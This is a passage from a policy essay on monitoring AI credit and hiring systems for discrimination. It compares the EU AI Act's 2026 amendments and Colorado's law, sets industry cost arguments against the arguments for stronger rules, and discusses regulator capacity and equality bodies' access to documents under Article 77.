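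The AI Act offers a different kind of protection to companies that test a system in a regulatory sandbox, under an authority's supervision. Vera Lúcia Raposo explains in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that companies that act in good faith and follow the agreed plan are safe from administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. Raposo thinks this reward is too small to attract many participants. For monitoring, however, the arrangement is sensible, because firms have one less reason to avoid looking for problems and applicants can still claim compensation for harm.

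Colorado gives firms 60 days to correct violations, but the attorney general may skip this period if the firm violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, CFO Dive reports. That exception carries a risk for firms that monitor their systems. If a future fairness law copied it, a lender that measured a gap could lose the 60 days because it knew about the gap, while a lender that never measured anything would keep them. Such a law would need to specify that a firm commits a knowing violation by leaving a problem uncorrected, not by detecting it.

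Under a workable rule, the regulator would waive the example lender's fines for the four months before the alarm if the lender reported the problem promptly, limited the harm and kept its records. The waiver would end if the lender was still refusing people on the same basis months later. The 96 people in group B whom the lender had refused before the alarm could still sue and use the monitoring records as evidence.

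Regulators can also make it riskier for deployers not to monitor their systems for discrimination. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected candidate any information can be one of the factors that support a presumption of discrimination. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to deployers that fail to keep legally required records.

### The case for lighter rules

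Much of the 2026 debate was about cost. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued that the European Commission's proposed changes to EU digital law did too little. Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said, "Europe cannot claim to simplify whilst leaving the heaviest compliance machinery intact."

In March more than 40 trade bodies, including Eurofinas, which represents consumer lenders, signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They cited the Commission's estimate that a small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. If the example lender paid €150,000 a year, it would pay about €31 for each of its 4,800 applications. A lender with the same costs and a hundred times as many applications would pay about 31 cents per application.

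The statement also cited a study that put initial costs at €600,000. That figure includes more than €200,000 for outside certification, which providers of credit models do not need because they assess their own systems. Neither estimate separates out the cost of comparing results by group after launch. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) estimates savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this figure is just as hard to apply because it covers a whole package of digital measures.

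Critics also object to vague standards. xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. The 2026 act that replaced it dropped the term. Governor Jared Polis called the new law "a model for the rest of the country" and said that replacing the old one would boost innovation.

Business groups still found the new act's draft rules too demanding. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) called some requirements "operationally infeasible" and said the state had published no quantitative analysis of their cost. The state had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this gave businesses "nothing concrete to plan against" and asked for at least twelve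 months between the final rules and the first duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws.

A third argument is that heavy rules deter useful systems. Raposo writes that a Union which "regulates itself out of its own AI industry serves nobody", and that uncertainty favours firms "with enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it". A lender that gave up its model might return to loan officers, whose decisions can be just as unfair and are harder to test.

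### The case for stronger rules

Supporters of stronger rules begin with harm that a refused applicant can't see. The European Disability Forum warned in *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* (2026) that the EU's changes create "a higher risk that people will be harmed without effective legal protection". Equinet and ENNHRI pointed out that AI systems can spread bias at a scale and speed that strain any public authority's ability to supervise them.

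EDRi opposed postponing the high-risk duties, arguing that the delay rewards providers for launching early because older systems may escape the duties. Equinet and ENNHRI added that postponement disadvantages responsible businesses that had already prepared. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking the state for stronger rules.

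Private incentives to monitor are also weak. The lender's bad loans don't rise in the downturn, and the business it loses by refusing creditworthy people never appears in its accounts. A manager who looked only at those accounts would have little reason to pay for tracking outcomes by group.

Supporters of lighter rules and of stronger ones agree that the EU's delay leaves the law uncertain. Raposo, who wants lighter rules, writes that the delay gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". EDRi, which wants stronger ones, says it "does not solve the legal certainty problem" and calls for timely guidance and properly resourced authorities. Vagueness is a good argument for making a duty more precise, but not for abolishing it. A requirement to report approval rates by group each quarter would be much clearer and less demanding for firms than a requirement to avoid "algorithmic discrimination".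 Colorado's legislature removed both the vague term and the yearly review, though it could have kept a narrower review.

The cost argument is strongest for small firms and for duties that produce only paperwork. It is weaker for monitoring approval rates, since a lender already records its decisions. The main extra costs are group data and staff time, and neither side has published a figure for them.

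### What regulators need in order to check

Many of the authorities that have to check whether firms comply are not ready. The EU's amending regulation gives the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this a more serious problem than the late technical standards, because the standards are voluntary but the Act can't work without national enforcement.

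**Pooled data** would help a regulator work out why group B's approval rate fell. The likely cause is the economy or the model itself if the rate fell at every lender using the model, but if it fell at only one, the regulator should check that lender's settings and data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, US mortgage lenders already give regulators a record of each application, including the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Most report once a year, by 1 March, so records from a downturn that began in October would arrive about five months later.

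**Access to logs** is useful only if deployers have kept them. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, while banks keep them under financial services law. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months would have none from before the downturn by the time a yearly test revealed it. The AI Office can order companies under its supervision to retain data, explain their systems and give access to them, and it can appoint outside experts. National authorities need similar powers for credit and hiring systems, and should use them as soon as they suspect a problem.

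**Technical staff** must be able to recalculate a ratio from a log, test a monitor and recognise when a sample is too small. The amending regulation calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but national authorities will oversee most credit and hiring systems. A small team could write one program that every lender runs on its own records, sending only totals to the regulator. DRCF also raised the possibility that regulators could accredit outside auditors. Without enough staff, a regulator may resort to waiting for complaints, as New York City did with its hiring law.

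### Article 77 and the equality bodies

Equality bodies understand discrimination but often lack access to the systems that may cause it. Article 77 of the AI Act, which is meant to help, originally let public bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documents directly from providers and deployers of high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendments, these bodies have to ask the market surveillance authority instead. The authority must obtain the documents from the company if necessary and pass them on "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific number of days.

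Equinet and ENNHRI opposed this change when the Commission proposed it. They warned of delays, filtered information and dependence on the other authority's "capacity and willingness to act". They also saw a possible conflict with Directive (EU) 2024/1499, which requires that equality bodies have effective rights to access the information they need to establish discrimination. EDF adds that the AI Act treats bias as a product defect and gives the main role to authorities that do not specialise in equality law. For a bank's credit model, that authority will usually be the financial supervisor.

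One argument for the new route is efficiency. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported a central point of contact for this reason, and a company would not have to answer the same request from several authorities. They also recommended clarifying the surveillance authorities' administrative role and protecting the independence of data protection authorities, according to CADE's *EU data protection bodies outline concerns ahead of Parliament debate*. The final text preserves any power that equality bodies have under other laws to question companies directly, so the change matters most in countries where national law gives them no such power.

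Suppose an equality body suspects that the example lender has become unfair to group B. It could use Article 77 to request the lender's fundamental rights impact assessment and other documents kept under the Act. But the Act does not expressly require a record of approval rates by group after launch, so the most useful document may not exist. If the documents are not enough, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. A test on the launch applicants would find nothing wrong, because the model has not changed. The equality body should therefore ask for a test on recent applications that compares them by group with those from launch.

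Even good access is of little use to a body that can't analyse what it receives. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission said that exercising any power under the AI Act "depends on secure and sufficient resources".
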